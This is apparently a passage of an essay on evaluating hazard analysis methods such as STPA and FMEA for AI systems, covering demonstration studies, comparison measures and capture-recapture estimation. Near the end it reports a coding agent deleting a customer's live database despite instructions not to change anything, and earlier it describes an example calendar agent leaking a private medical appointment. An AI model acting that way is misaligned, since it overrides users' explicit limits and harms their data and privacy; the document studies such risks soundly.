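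They also claim that STPA cannot identify mistakes made during development, such as an incomplete reward function, unless analysts add the development process to the diagram. Any diagram that leaves out the developers has this limitation, but STPA already allows analysts to include them. Rismani's unmodified STPA of the text-to-image product included the product team as a controller and examined how the team chose thresholds for filtering the training data.

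The published extracts from Qi's two papers allow a limited comparison that the papers do not make. The hierarchical HAZOP has "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed" among its new guide words. DeepSTPA adds the same four words as subcategories of unsafe control action. Some of the findings also match:

| Problem | In the hierarchical HAZOP | In DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
| A developer chooses unsuitable training settings | Deviation "wrong setting" | Unsafe control action |
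| The model examines the image through a window of unsuitable size | Cause of faulty feature extraction | Unsafe control action |

The second problem concerns the kernel size, the size of the image patch that one part of the network examines at a time. The problem counts as a cause in one paper and as an unsafe control action in the other, but an engineer would fix it the same way.

The two analyses probably revealed the same problems because both covered the development process and the inside of the model as well as the whole system, and because they shared several prompting words. The comparison is weak evidence about the methods themselves, since the analyses shared a lead author and examined different systems. It fits the explanation that the scope of an analysis determines much of what the analysts find, whether they call the method HAZOP or STPA.

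### Do the methods complement each other?

Researchers in this area often conclude that STPA and the older methods complement each other. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* makes a similar point outside AI. It attributes the difference between FMEA and STPA to their underlying theories, which direct analysts to different aspects of risk and can lead them to different causes and remedies.

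This conclusion conflicts with the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find. If that claim were true, a company that had done STPA well would gain nothing from adding SHARD or FMEA. The robot researchers repeat the claim but use SHARD for the technical half of the work. They may have had practical reasons, since guide words are quick to apply to a flow diagram. Their studies do not show which of the two positions is right.

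The mammography and dressing studies were almost certain to conclude that the methods complement each other. If one team looks only for problems that come from the robot and another looks only for problems that come from its users, their lists will differ whatever methods they use. The researchers could have swapped the methods, using STPA for the robot and SHARD for the users, or used SHARD for both, and they would still have had two different lists that together covered more than either did alone.

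The coding-agent study has a similar but milder problem. Carlucci and colleagues chose their methods partly because they expected the coverage to be complementary, and each method began with its own question. The text-to-image study provides better evidence because Rismani applied both methods to the same three scopes. The FMEA covered each filtering step in detail, while the STPA drew attention to relations between teams. But even there, the teams appeared as controllers in the STPA diagram and had no steps of their own in the data-processing FMEA.

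The strongest support comes from the driver-assistance comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, where each list included items missing from the other. But two teams using the same method would also have produced different lists.

In the earlier example of 100 hazards, two independent teams using the same method would find about 84 between them. Two teams using different methods would therefore have to find more than 84 before anyone could attribute the extra hazards to combining methods rather than to adding a second team.

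A mixed pair might do better because two FMEA teams may overlook the same hazards if nothing in FMEA prompts them to look there. Their misses would then not be independent, and together they would find fewer than 84. An STPA team could find some of the hazards that FMEA teams miss, and an FMEA team could do the same for STPA. To test this on an AI system, researchers would need to compare mixed pairs with pairs that use one method twice, giving every team the same question and scope. None of the studies above included a pair of teams that used the same method.

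## Why most work on STPA for AI consists of demonstrations

Researchers who apply STPA to an AI system usually apply no other hazard analysis method to it. A typical paper begins with the complaint that AI evaluations test models in isolation. The researchers then choose one to three systems, gather what information they can, work through the four steps of STPA and publish some of the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios they find. Many also adapt the method. The usual conclusion is that STPA suits AI and reveals problems that narrower tests miss.

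A demonstration paper can support the claim that STPA is usable on AI, but not that it finds more than FMEA or HAZOP would.

### The literature up to 2023 and since

The paper that introduced DeepSTPA also contains a survey. Qi and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for STPA, or the accident model behind it, together with machine learning, robotics or learning-enabled systems. They found 144 papers and kept the 31 that actually combined the two topics, all published between 2015 and 2023.

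Eleven of the 31 papers analysed road vehicles and five analysed ships. All of them produced safety requirements, and four also produced test cases. Seventeen modified STPA or combined it with another method or tool, such as fault trees or ChatGPT. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. Qi and colleagues designed DeepSTPA partly to fill this gap.

One of the survey's questions was how effective STPA is for systems that learn. Its table has columns for the property protected, the system, the modification, the output and the process modelled, but none for a comparison method or how the findings were checked. Judging by their titles, at least two of the 31 papers compared methods. One is Sun, Li and Zio's study of emergency braking, and the other compares an extension of STPA with another technique on autonomous ships. The braking system had no learned controller,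 so probably fewer than 31 of the papers are about a trained model.

Since 2023, the AI systems studied have changed more than the type of study. Researchers have moved on to medical predictions, image generators, coding agents and welfare decisions, and the losses they consider now include privacy, fair treatment and human control over AI. Several include developers in the control structure. But Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) observed in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that, outside traditional safety-critical fields, existing studies largely discuss only the potential use of hazard analysis.

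### Five demonstrations

Five papers show the range of this work. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning program that sets insulin doses, and the use of image generators for storyboards. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) examined the scores that most American states use to flag possible misuse of prescription drugs, and a facial recognition system for the police.

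*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI, and applies them to an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent watches chats for bomb threats. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar.

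The last paper, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), concerns Avola, an automated tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess welfare claims. Avola applies rules that people derived from the law and does not use machine learning. City staff, ombudsman staff and civil society organisations helped map the system before the researchers did the STPA.

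| Study | System | Analysts | Output | STPA contrasted with | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Sepsis alert, insulin dosing, storyboards | Lead author, with comments from co-authors | Nine control diagrams and a guideline | Audits of a model or dataset | STPA works for AI with some adaptation |
| Jatho and colleagues | Prescription score, facial recognition | Teams of seven and five, each with an STPA expert | For facial recognition, 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions | Earlier research on the prescription score | STPA is a repeatable way to find social and ethical risks |
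| Barrett and colleagues | Generic control loop, imaginary chat monitor | The five authors | Table of causes to use as prompts | No tested alternative | The table helps analysts find AI-related causes |
| Doshi and colleagues | Calendar agent with three tools | The research team | Two requirements, two formal specifications | Safeguards that rely on AI models | STPA and formal rules can lead to guarantees |
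| de Troya and colleagues | Avola | The authors, using six participants' maps | Four narrative loss scenarios | The city's public algorithm register | Participants helped to reveal hazards that the register did not |

### What the papers contrast STPA with

None of the five papers reports a second hazard analysis. When the researchers compare STPA with something else, it is usually a narrower kind of test or a poorer source of information.

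The sepsis case includes a doctor who misunderstands the alert and misdiagnoses the baby. Rismani and colleagues write that this hazard "would not surface" from an analysis of the model or dataset alone, because the model could still do well in an accuracy audit. They are right, but an accuracy audit isn't designed to examine what doctors do. A process FMEA of the ward's procedure would be a more informative comparison, because "doctor reads the alert" would be one of its steps and "doctor misreads the alert" an obvious failure mode. Rismani had used both FMEA and STPA in the earlier text-to-image comparison, the source of the storyboard case, but she applied only STPA to the two medical systems.

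The prescription study examines scores that states adopted to reduce addiction and overdose deaths. The scores are optimised to target drug diversion, the illegal distribution or abuse of prescribed drugs. The two goals can conflict, since a patient whom a doctor turns away because of a high score may look for something more dangerous elsewhere. Jatho and colleagues write that identifying this mismatch originally took substantial research, while it came up in the first steps of STPA.

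However, the mismatch was already known, and the analysts relied on published research to reconstruct a system they could not inspect. The error rates they report also come from that research, including the finding that only 11 per cent of the patients in the top 1 per cent of scores were true positives. Their account doesn't show how quickly a team without this knowledge would have noticed the mismatch. The analysts in the nuclear cooling test had no such prior knowledge.

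Jatho and colleagues also call STPA repeatable. To show that, at least two teams would have to analyse the same system independently and reach similar results. Only one team analysed each of their two systems, and four people were on both teams.

In the calendar study, the agent moves a work meeting because the user has an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, then reveals the appointment in its email to coworkers. Doshi and colleagues compare their approach with safeguards in which a second AI model screens messages and may miss such a leak. Because this compares ways of enforcing a requirement, it provides little evidence about ways of finding one. The leak was also their motivating example, so they did not need STPA to discover it.

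Their version of STPA is also unusual. It goes from stakeholders and their values to losses, then to the behaviour that could cause a loss, and then to requirements. The steps they describe don't include a control structure or unsafe control actions, which are the parts that supporters credit with STPA's advantage. Even if a study like this one went well, it would be hard to count the result as evidence for the theory behind STPA.

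De Troya and colleagues do make a comparison, but it is between two amounts of information rather than two methods. The city's register describes Avola's data, its legal basis and the complaints procedure. The researchers added interviews, internal documents and the participants' maps, and found hazards that were not apparent from the register alone. A HAZOP team with the same extra information might have found them too. The researchers also obtained the city's earlier assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights. They could have compared the risks listed in it with the STPA results, but they used it as a source for the STPA instead.

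Barrett and colleagues say that they did not compare their framework with others and do not claim that it is the best. They justify choosing STPA with theory, Leveson's reports about systems without AI, and earlier demonstrations such as Mylius's.

### Obstacles that the papers document

The papers do not explain in any detail why they use only one method. Several obstacles to comparing methods are well documented, but their effect on the number of comparisons is mostly inferred.

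One of these obstacles is access. Jatho and colleagues had no direct access to the law-enforcement version of the facial recognition system, the prescription score, or the data behind either. They worked from user manuals, patents, company descriptions and government testimony. The coding-agent researchers also had only public documents. Rismani and colleagues chose their cases partly because they could work closely with the developers.

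The Dutch study shows how little an outsider may learn even from a government that publishes a register of its algorithms. The register listed two impact assessments the city had carried out on Avola, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights, but not their findings. In the fundamental rights assessment, which the city shared with de Troya and colleagues, the answer to a question about error measures was that errors happen but are too marginal to quantify.

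Insiders can also have trouble modeling their systems. In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. One research scientist said it is very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire system. Analysts have to write down much the same kind of model in the second step of STPA.

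Poor access explains why so many control structures are simplified or imaginary. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of comparisons, because researchers can apply two methods to the same incomplete information, as they did in the text-to-image study.

The need for expertise is another obstacle. Hong and colleagues name two main difficulties in using hazard analysis, the amount of labour and the dependence on highly experienced safety engineers. Jatho and colleagues relied on the same STPA expert for both of their teams. They warn that STPA results depend much more on the experts involved than the results of a conventional safety analysis do.

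The practitioners in the interview study had no expertise in safety engineering. They heard a five-minute introduction to each method, FMEA and STPA, and had about ten minutes to discuss each, so the study records first impressions. Most thought both methods would give their work a useful structure. They expected STPA to require more new skills than FMEA, because many already did something like FMEA. One product manager thought that companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person". Others said that employers judge product teams by what they launch, which discourages long risk assessments that can delay a launch.

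Hong and colleagues' analysis of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails illustrates the labour involved. They used a language model to help with each step and deliberately looked beyond severe harms. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they then merged into 50. The STPA handbook recommends at most ten hazards. Some of the 50 would not meet the handbook's definition of a hazard. For example, the lack of a central dashboard is a missing safeguard. They explored safeguards for three of the 50 hazards and then analysed one control action. They write that without technical support the work can feel like a bureaucratic exercise.

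A comparison adds a second analysis to this workload and requires analysts who are about equally good at both methods. If experts are scarce, a trial can use beginners, as the Stuttgart experiment showed. Rismani and colleagues taught their guideline to a graduate class and used the students' feedback to improve it. If half the class had used FMEA, the course could also have produced a small comparison.

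Published work also shows that the findings are hard to check. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework would apply to AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas, and note that no evidence on this can exist yet. The problem also affects current products. Practitioners told Rismani and colleagues that companies have no rigorous way to identify social and ethical harms after a launch unless users, journalists or outside auditors report them.

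Researchers therefore tend to check whether a finding is plausible. In the three case studies, the lead author compared the hazards with the literature and consulted experts on the systems. This catches some mistakes, but it favours familiar hazards, because the literature offers no support for a real hazard that nobody has written about. Relying on plausibility also makes comparing methods less attractive, because if two methods produce different lists and nobody can tell which hazards are real, researchers may learn only that the lists differ.

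This obstacle applies more to some AI systems than to others. The mismatch in the prescription scores was a known problem before Jatho and colleagues began, so they could have given the system to analysts who did not know about the mismatch.

Finally, the research questions show that most of these researchers weren't trying to compare STPA with other methods. Rismani and colleagues asked how the steps of STPA carry over to AI and what they offer an analyst. Doshi and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and meant to show feasibility. It makes sense to establish feasibility first, since a trial of two methods is a waste of effort if one of them can't be applied to the system.

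This explanation becomes weaker every year. The oldest paper in the survey by Qi and colleagues dates from 2015, and 14 of the 31 papers used STPA without modifying it. Rismani and colleagues found that the step of identifying unsafe control actions needed only minimal changes for AI. The feasibility question now has a fairly clear answer, at least for systems with a defined use, but it is less settled for general-purpose models. Some of the practitioners asked how FMEA or STPA would work on a system with no particular application, and Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose an agent with one narrow task.

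### Causes that remain inferences

AI systems may change too quickly for a second analysis. The insulin program adjusts its behaviour during use, and developers may retrain or update an image generator after release. Rismani and colleagues advise analysts to update an STPA as the product changes. In the Dutch study, participants from civil society asked whether the city's impact assessments still applied to the current version of Avola.

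Such changes could spoil a comparison in which one analysis follows the other. In the insulin case, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months, so a second team that started afterwards might have analysed a different program. But none of the five papers reports abandoning a comparison for this reason, and researchers could avoid the problem by giving both teams the same description of the system as it stood on a given date.

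New versions of a method may also be easier to publish than tests of existing ones. The literature fits this explanation. More than half of the papers in the survey modified STPA or combined it with another technique, and all five of the recent papers adapt it, extend it or add a new way of gathering information. Rismani and colleagues state that their contribution is the adaptations, not the system-level view, which STPA already had. Practitioners in the interview study said companies typically reward research teams for publishing papers.

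None of this shows that reviewers or editors prefer adaptations. The same pattern would result if researchers modified STPA because AI systems need it. Deciding between these explanations would take evidence about which papers researchers submitted and which ones journals rejected, and none of these studies collected any.

The interviews suggest another cause, though this is also an inference. Participants were interested in exploring STPA only if they could see concrete evidence of how it worked and what it delivered. Companies control access to much of what a good comparison needs, including real control structures, incident records and engineers who know the system. If companies wait for evidence before they take part, and researchers can't produce it without them, the comparisons don't happen. Rismani and colleagues called for empirical studies of whether methods like these identify risks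 in practice, and the demonstrations published since then have only partly answered that call.

### What demonstrations are good for

Demonstrations give practitioners part of the evidence they asked for. An engineer who has never seen an STPA can follow one from a loss to a requirement and judge whether the result would be useful. The guideline by Rismani and colleagues adds instructions and a worked example on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Such teaching material also makes later comparisons easier, because researchers can use it to train analysts consistently.

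Some demonstrations yield requirements that developers can use immediately. Doshi and colleagues turned two requirements into precise rules: the agent must not send anyone other people's private event details, and it must email every attendee after it changes an event. They then described the agent in Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak, but it found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules work within the model, although Alloy can search only for hazards that someone has described to it.

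The Dutch study produced a different kind of practical finding. According to the city's assessment of Avola, nobody tracked error measures, and de Troya and colleagues reasoned that caseworkers might be handling complaints one at a time, in which case a systematic error could continue for years unnoticed. The city can start counting errors and complaints without knowing whether a HAZOP would have led to the same advice.

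This is a strong defence of demonstrations for an organisation that has never done a hazard analysis. Its realistic alternative to STPA may be an informal discussion, and a demonstration gives it a reason to try something more systematic. The defence is much weaker for an organisation that already uses FMEA and has to decide whether to replace it. That decision depends on which hazards FMEA would miss. Demonstrations show only which hazards STPA can find, so more of them would not help.

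The calendar agent shows how easily a reader can confuse the two. The guide words of SHARD, the software version of HAZOP, apply well to the agent's emails. "Omission" means that an attendee never hears about a change, and "late" means that the attendee hears after the meeting. These two lead to the requirement that the agent promptly notify everyone. "Value" means that the email has the wrong content, such as a private medical appointment, which leads to the other requirement. Three guide words that predate AI agents therefore lead to both requirements that the adapted STPA produced.

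Anyone who has read the two requirements knows what to look for, so this exercise shows only that SHARD can express both hazards. To learn whether a SHARD team would have found them, researchers would have to give the description of the agent to analysts who had not seen the STPA.

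## Measuring what an analysis found and what it missed

If two teams analyzed the same description of the calendar agent with different methods, researchers would have two lists of findings and would have to decide which was better. Most published comparisons measure what is on the lists, but Mylius objects to unsystematic searches because of what they miss.

### Seven measures on one example

In this invented example, two teams use different methods to analyse the image generator from the first section. Team A reports 40 findings, and judges accept 30 as valid, meaning that the problem could occur in the system as described and could lead to a loss. Team B reports 25 findings, of which 24 are valid. Both teams find 18 of the valid problems, Team A alone finds another 12, and Team B alone finds another six, for a total of 36 different problems.

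| Measure | Definition | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | Findings reported | 40 | 25 |
| Unique findings | Valid findings that the other team lacks | 12 | 6 |
| Overlap | Shared findings ÷ all different valid findings | 18/36 = 0.50 | 18/36 = 0.50 |
| Coverage | Categories with at least one valid finding ÷ all categories | 4/6 = 0.67 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Precision | Valid findings ÷ findings reported | 30/40 = 0.75 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
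| Recall | Valid findings ÷ all real problems in the system | Unknown | Unknown |
| Weighted recall | Recall with each problem multiplied by its severity | Unknown | Unknown |

Team A leads on the first two measures and team B on coverage and precision. Each measure can also be misleading.

Comparing raw counts favors the analysis with the longer list, and in STPA the length of the list depends heavily on the diagram. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions (four types for each action) and 320 loss scenarios (four types for each unsafe control action). Their software asks a language model for as many findings as the user wants, and they requested 50 per prompt in their experiments. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026),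 in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type. A language model then fills each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. With models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. A team that draws a more detailed diagram will get a longer list from such a tool.

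A team's number of unique findings depends on how well the other team did. If team B worked for another day and found 10 of team A's 12 unique problems, A's score would drop to 2 even though its list had not changed.

Two poor analyses can have a perfect overlap of 1.00, for example when both teams report only the same three obvious problems. Low overlap is more informative, because two complete lists would match. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) used this reasoning to compare two methods at a London service for patients on the blood thinner warfarin. One group of five staff used a health-care version of FMEA and found 72 risks. A matched group used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a form of guided brainstorming, and found 61. Each group fully matched fewer than 30 per cent of the other's risks, so at least one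 list was far from complete.

A category with one trivial finding adds as much to coverage as a category with ten serious ones. Coverage also depends on who drew up the categories.

A team can score well on precision by being cautious or vague. One that reports only "the product may harm someone" scores 1.00. Precision and recall also tend to trade off, as *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) illustrates with a preparatory task for STPA. Language models had to list all the sensors or actuators mentioned in a specification, a task with a checkable answer. Recall levelled off at about 92 per cent, while precision fell steadily as the researchers added queries. Hazard analysts face the same trade-off when they decide whether to write down a doubtful idea, so a study that reports only recall rewards teams for writing down everything.

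### What weighting by severity adds

A company would rather learn of one way its product could ruin a person's life than of ten ways it could annoy someone, so it makes sense to weight the findings. Suppose that four of the 36 known problems are serious. Both teams found one of them, and only team B found the other three. If a serious problem counts for w ordinary ones, the teams score

A: 29 + w  B: 20 + 4w

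Team A is ahead when w is below 3, and team B is ahead when it is above 3. The comparison therefore depends on the value of w, which the usual severity scales do not provide. On a scale from 1 to 10, an 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* applies this objection to the risk priority number, which multiplies three such ratings. With severity written first, 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both equal 192, but one more point of severity raises the first score to 256 and the second only to 216. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) shows the consequences at an English cancer centre. A team there gave treating the wrong patient the maximum severity of 10 but rated it as unlikely and easy to detect, so it scored 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and ranked 31st out of 36 failure modes. Positioning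 a patient wrongly by less than 5 millimetres scored 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 and ranked fourth.

Researchers can avoid choosing a weight by reporting recall separately for the most serious losses. In the example, the two teams together found four serious problems, of which team B found all four and team A found one. These counts are easier to interpret than a weighted total. The judges should rate severity themselves, since a team that rates its own findings can inflate its score.

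### A common unit and blind judges

All of these measures depend on what counts as one finding. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* includes a study that applied FMEA and STPA to the same radiosurgery system. The FMEA identified 132 failure modes, and the STPA identified 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios. STPA therefore found fewer than two-thirds as many problems as FMEA if one counts unsafe control actions, but more than three times as many if one counts causal scenarios.

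Researchers need to translate both lists into the same unit before counting anything. A suitable unit is a causal path from a condition to a loss, with each step written down. For the image generator, one path might start with a time limit on the image check that is too short (condition). When the limit expires, the product shows unchecked pictures (event), a user receives a sexual image of a real person (hazard), and that person's reputation suffers (loss).

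Without such a unit, a team can turn this one finding into three by listing it separately for the website, the phone app and the interface for outside developers. If all three use the same time limit, the judges should count one path, because correcting the limit once removes the problem everywhere. If the phone app has its own limit, they should count two, because there are two conditions to correct. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team split positioning errors at 5 millimetres for a similar reason, since only larger errors triggered a review by an independent expert. They acknowledge that such splits increase the total.

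Splitting findings can also change the other team's score. Suppose team A divides each of its 12 unique findings into three. Its valid findings rise from 30 to 54, and the combined list grows from 36 to 60. Team B's share of the combined list falls from 24/36 = 0.67 to 24/60 = 0.40, although its own findings have not changed.

Counting causal paths can bias the comparison. An FMEA row that gives "software defect" as its cause becomes a path with a vague beginning, while an STPA scenario often includes more of the steps. Researchers who reject incomplete paths will favour STPA, and those who fill in the gaps themselves will credit FMEA with work its analysts didn't do. It is fairer to report complete and incomplete paths separately.

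The judges who match the paths should not know which method produced them. Someone else has to rewrite the paths in plain language, without terms such as "unsafe control action" and "failure mode", and shuffle the lists together. Two judges can then decide independently which paths are valid and which describe the same problem.

Potts and colleagues show how difficult the matching is. Two of the researchers compared the lists independently and reached a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then added a category for partial matches, such as pairing "unaware of patient transport needs" with a failure to identify any special requirement of a patient, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Both had sat in on the two workshops, so they were not blind to the method.

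Software can match findings without information about which method produced them, but the results depend on the matching rule. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool compared identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. The current version compares the words in two findings. When Tetteh and colleagues tried matching by meaning instead, the match rate rose by 43 to 61 percentage points. They treat the higher rate as an upper bound because findings with similar meanings may describe different problems.

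### Estimating what neither team found

Calculating recall requires the total number of real problems, which nobody knows. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. If many fish in the second sample are marked, the first catch must have included a large part of the population. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that software engineers have used this method since 1992 to estimate how many faults their inspectors missed.

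For two teams with n₁ and n₂ valid findings, of which m are shared, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In the example, N = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Team B found 18 of team A's 30 problems, or 60 per cent. If B also found 60 per cent of all the problems, the total is 24 / 0.60 = 40. The teams found 36 between them, so about four remain undiscovered. Estimated recall is 30/40 = 0.75 for team A and 24/40 = 0.60 for team B.

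The estimate depends on how accurately the judges match findings. If they recognised only 12 of the 18 shared findings, the estimate would rise to 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. Potts and colleagues estimated that the warfarin service had 190 risks in total, using a small-sample variant of the formula and counting each partial match as half a match. The same calculation would give about 150 if partial matches counted in full and about 258 if they did not count.

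A shared blind spot causes a more serious error. Suppose the image generator has another 20 problems that arise when outside companies build its output into their own products. Neither team looked beyond the company's own product, so neither could find them. The real total is then 60, so true recall is 30/60 = 0.50 for team A and 24/60 = 0.40 for team B. But the two lists are the same as before, so the formula still gives 40 and leaves out the additional 20.

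The error is smaller but still present when some problems are merely harder to find than others. Let p and q be the two teams' average chances of finding a problem, and let c be the covariance between those chances, which is positive when the problems that are easy for one team are also easy for the other. The estimate will then be roughly

N(estimated) = N(true) / (1 + c / pq)

In the blind-spot example, p = 0.50 and q = 0.40, so independent teams would both find 20 per cent of the problems. The teams in the example both find 18 of 60, or 30 per cent, so c = 0.10 and the estimate is 60 / (1 + 0.10/0.20) = 40.

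*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared capture-recapture estimates with the actual number of defects in requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommends a version of the method that allows some defects to be harder to detect than others. A comparison of two hazard analysis methods with one team each has only two "inspectors". Two teams are also too few to check whether their findings are independent, which takes at least three sources, as *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains for disease records.

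In the driver-assistance comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, STPA produced 22 findings and FMEA produced 21 rows. The estimated total is about 42 if the overlap is counted as 11 STPA findings, or about 36 if it is counted as 13 FMEA rows. The two lists contain 30 different findings, which suggests that the analysts missed only about six to 12 problems. But neither list included gaps in training data or human error, so the estimate leaves out these whole classes of problem too.

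Dependence can also push the estimate too high. Teams that look in different places share few findings, which makes the formula return a large total. In the robot-dressing study, one analysis covered the robot's errors and the other covered the user's. If the two lists had nothing in common, the formula would divide by zero. Supporters of STPA expect it to find different problems from FMEA, which would raise the estimate, but giving both teams the same description of the system makes them more likely to miss the same problems, which would lower it. Comparing two lists can't show which effect is larger, so the capture-recapture estimate is best treated as a rough check. An estimate far above the number of findings in the combined list suggests that both teams may have missed a lot, but an estimate close to that number is only weak evidence that they missed little.

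### Four substitutes for a list of true hazards

Sadeghi (2023), in *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, found that researchers do not commonly validate hazard analyses and that practitioners lack clear guidance on how to do it. The thesis proposes a framework of 15 tests of whether an STPA is comprehensive, accurate and credible. In interviews reported in *Reasonableness of a proposed System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) validation framework* (Sadeghi and Goerlandt, 2023), STPA experts valued the framework's guidance on checking each step. Their approval suggests that the tests are sensible, but Sadeghi notes that the framework still needs testing in practice. Showing that analyses which pass the tests miss fewer hazards would require a list of real hazards to compare them against.

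Instead of such a list, researchers can ask specialists who know the system to write down its hazards, then measure each team's recall as the share of those hazards that it found. But the specialists have to do a hazard analysis themselves to write this reference list, and they can miss hazards too. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, the researchers asked 56 health professionals to review FMEAs of how two hospitals used two antibiotics. Only three replied. The first questioned the scoring scales, the second named important failures that the teams had missed, such as not checking for allergies, and the third had nothing to add. The FMEAs would have had lower recall against a reference list written by the second reviewer than against one written by the third.

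A simple scoring rule based on an expert list also counts a real problem as a false alarm if the experts overlooked it. Judges should therefore assess findings that are not on the list before calculating precision. Experts who trained in one method may also write a list that resembles that method's output.

The second substitute is the pooled findings of all the methods. In the example, team A found 30 of the 36 pooled problems and team B found 24, so their pooled recall is 0.83 and 0.67. The Stuttgart experiment used a cruder version that did not remove duplicates. Pooling takes little work and needs no outside experts, but it can only overstate recall, because the pool leaves out everything that all the teams missed. The scores also depend on who took part. If a third team added 14 new problems, the pool would grow to 50, and the first two teams' recall would drop to 0.60 and 0.48.

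At the warfarin service, the combined results of the two workshops left out known problems. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key danger, but it was largely absent from both workshops. Potts and colleagues attribute this to the scope, since both groups worked from the same diagram of tasks under the service's direct control. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although staff took blood samples.

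Unlike the first two substitutes, planted flaws provide a known answer. Researchers build a test system, put flaws into it and count how many each team finds. For an AI product, they might remove one group of users from the training data, or make a monthly report omit the cases that matter. But the researchers choose the flaws, and the mix can decide which method finds more. Suppose that FMEA teams find 80 per cent of component failures and 30 per cent of unsafe interactions, while STPA teams find 50 and 80 per cent. FMEA teams would then find more flaws overall only if component failures made up more than 62.5 per cent of those planted.

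| Flaws planted | FMEA recall | STPA recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 component failures, 20 interactions | 22/40 = 0.55 | 26/40 = 0.65 |
| 30 component failures, 10 interactions | 27/40 = 0.68 | 23/40 = 0.58 |

Reporting recall for each type of flaw solves this part of the problem, but it does not make the planted flaws realistic. People can plant only the flaws they can think of, and those are probably easier to find than flaws nobody expected. The test system will also contain flaws that nobody planted, so judges still have to examine the findings that don't match a planted flaw before calculating precision.

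### Using incidents that happened later

The last substitute is a record of incidents. Researchers give the teams a description of a system as it stood on some date, then compare the teams' findings with the incidents that followed. The hazards behind these incidents are certainly real, and no supporter of either method chose them.

Two hospital studies show what such a comparison can reveal, although each tested only one method. At the cancer centre, the FMEA had not predicted 13 of 38 reported incidents, including six delays and three problems with appointment times. Gilmore and Rowbottom think the team concentrated on incorrect actions and neglected late or missing ones. In the antibiotics study, 13 of 22 incidents were of types the FMEA teams had foreseen, and seven of the other nine were omitted doses. The incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009 and the FMEAs from 2009, so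 the teams could have known about the incidents they left out.

These misses suggest a fair test for STPA, which prompts analysts to look for missing and late actions. HAZOP and SHARD also prompt analysts to look for them, so if STPA did better than the two FMEAs above, that would not show that analysts need a control structure to find such problems.

Incident records have large gaps. One study cited in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* found that a reporting system captured about 6 per cent of the adverse events found by a review of patient records. Another found that staff reported only 1 per cent of prescribing errors. The records also include incidents that a hazard analysis was never meant to cover. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops*, only 133 of 304 reports were relevant to the clinic's FMEA, including all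 six adverse events and 31 of the 32 near misses, but only 96 of the 266 inconveniences. Researchers therefore need to decide which incidents count before they see the teams' lists.

A team also gets no credit for finding a hazard if the company fixes it, because the incident then never happens. Researchers can avoid this by withholding the teams' findings from the company until the observation period ends, but that would be unethical for serious hazards. Alternatively, they can choose a system whose incidents have already happened and give the old documents to new analysts, but this introduces hindsight bias.

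Incidents involving AI products provide suitable cases. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything. In January 2026, xAI restricted image editing in its chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children.

Hindsight would spoil a test on the Replit case in several ways. Many analysts have heard of the incident and would look for it. A system description written after the incident would probably mention that the agent worked directly on the live database, because that is now known to have mattered, whereas one from June 2025 might not. Judges who know the outcome might accept a vague finding such as "agent makes an unwanted change" as a successful prediction. If the analysts use a language model, as Tetteh and colleagues do, its training data may include accounts of the incident.

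In the Grok case, a team that listed the hazard would have shown very little, because people knew long before 2026 that image generators could produce such pictures. The useful test is whether the team would have identified why the company's safeguards did not prevent them, but outsiders may not know the reason.

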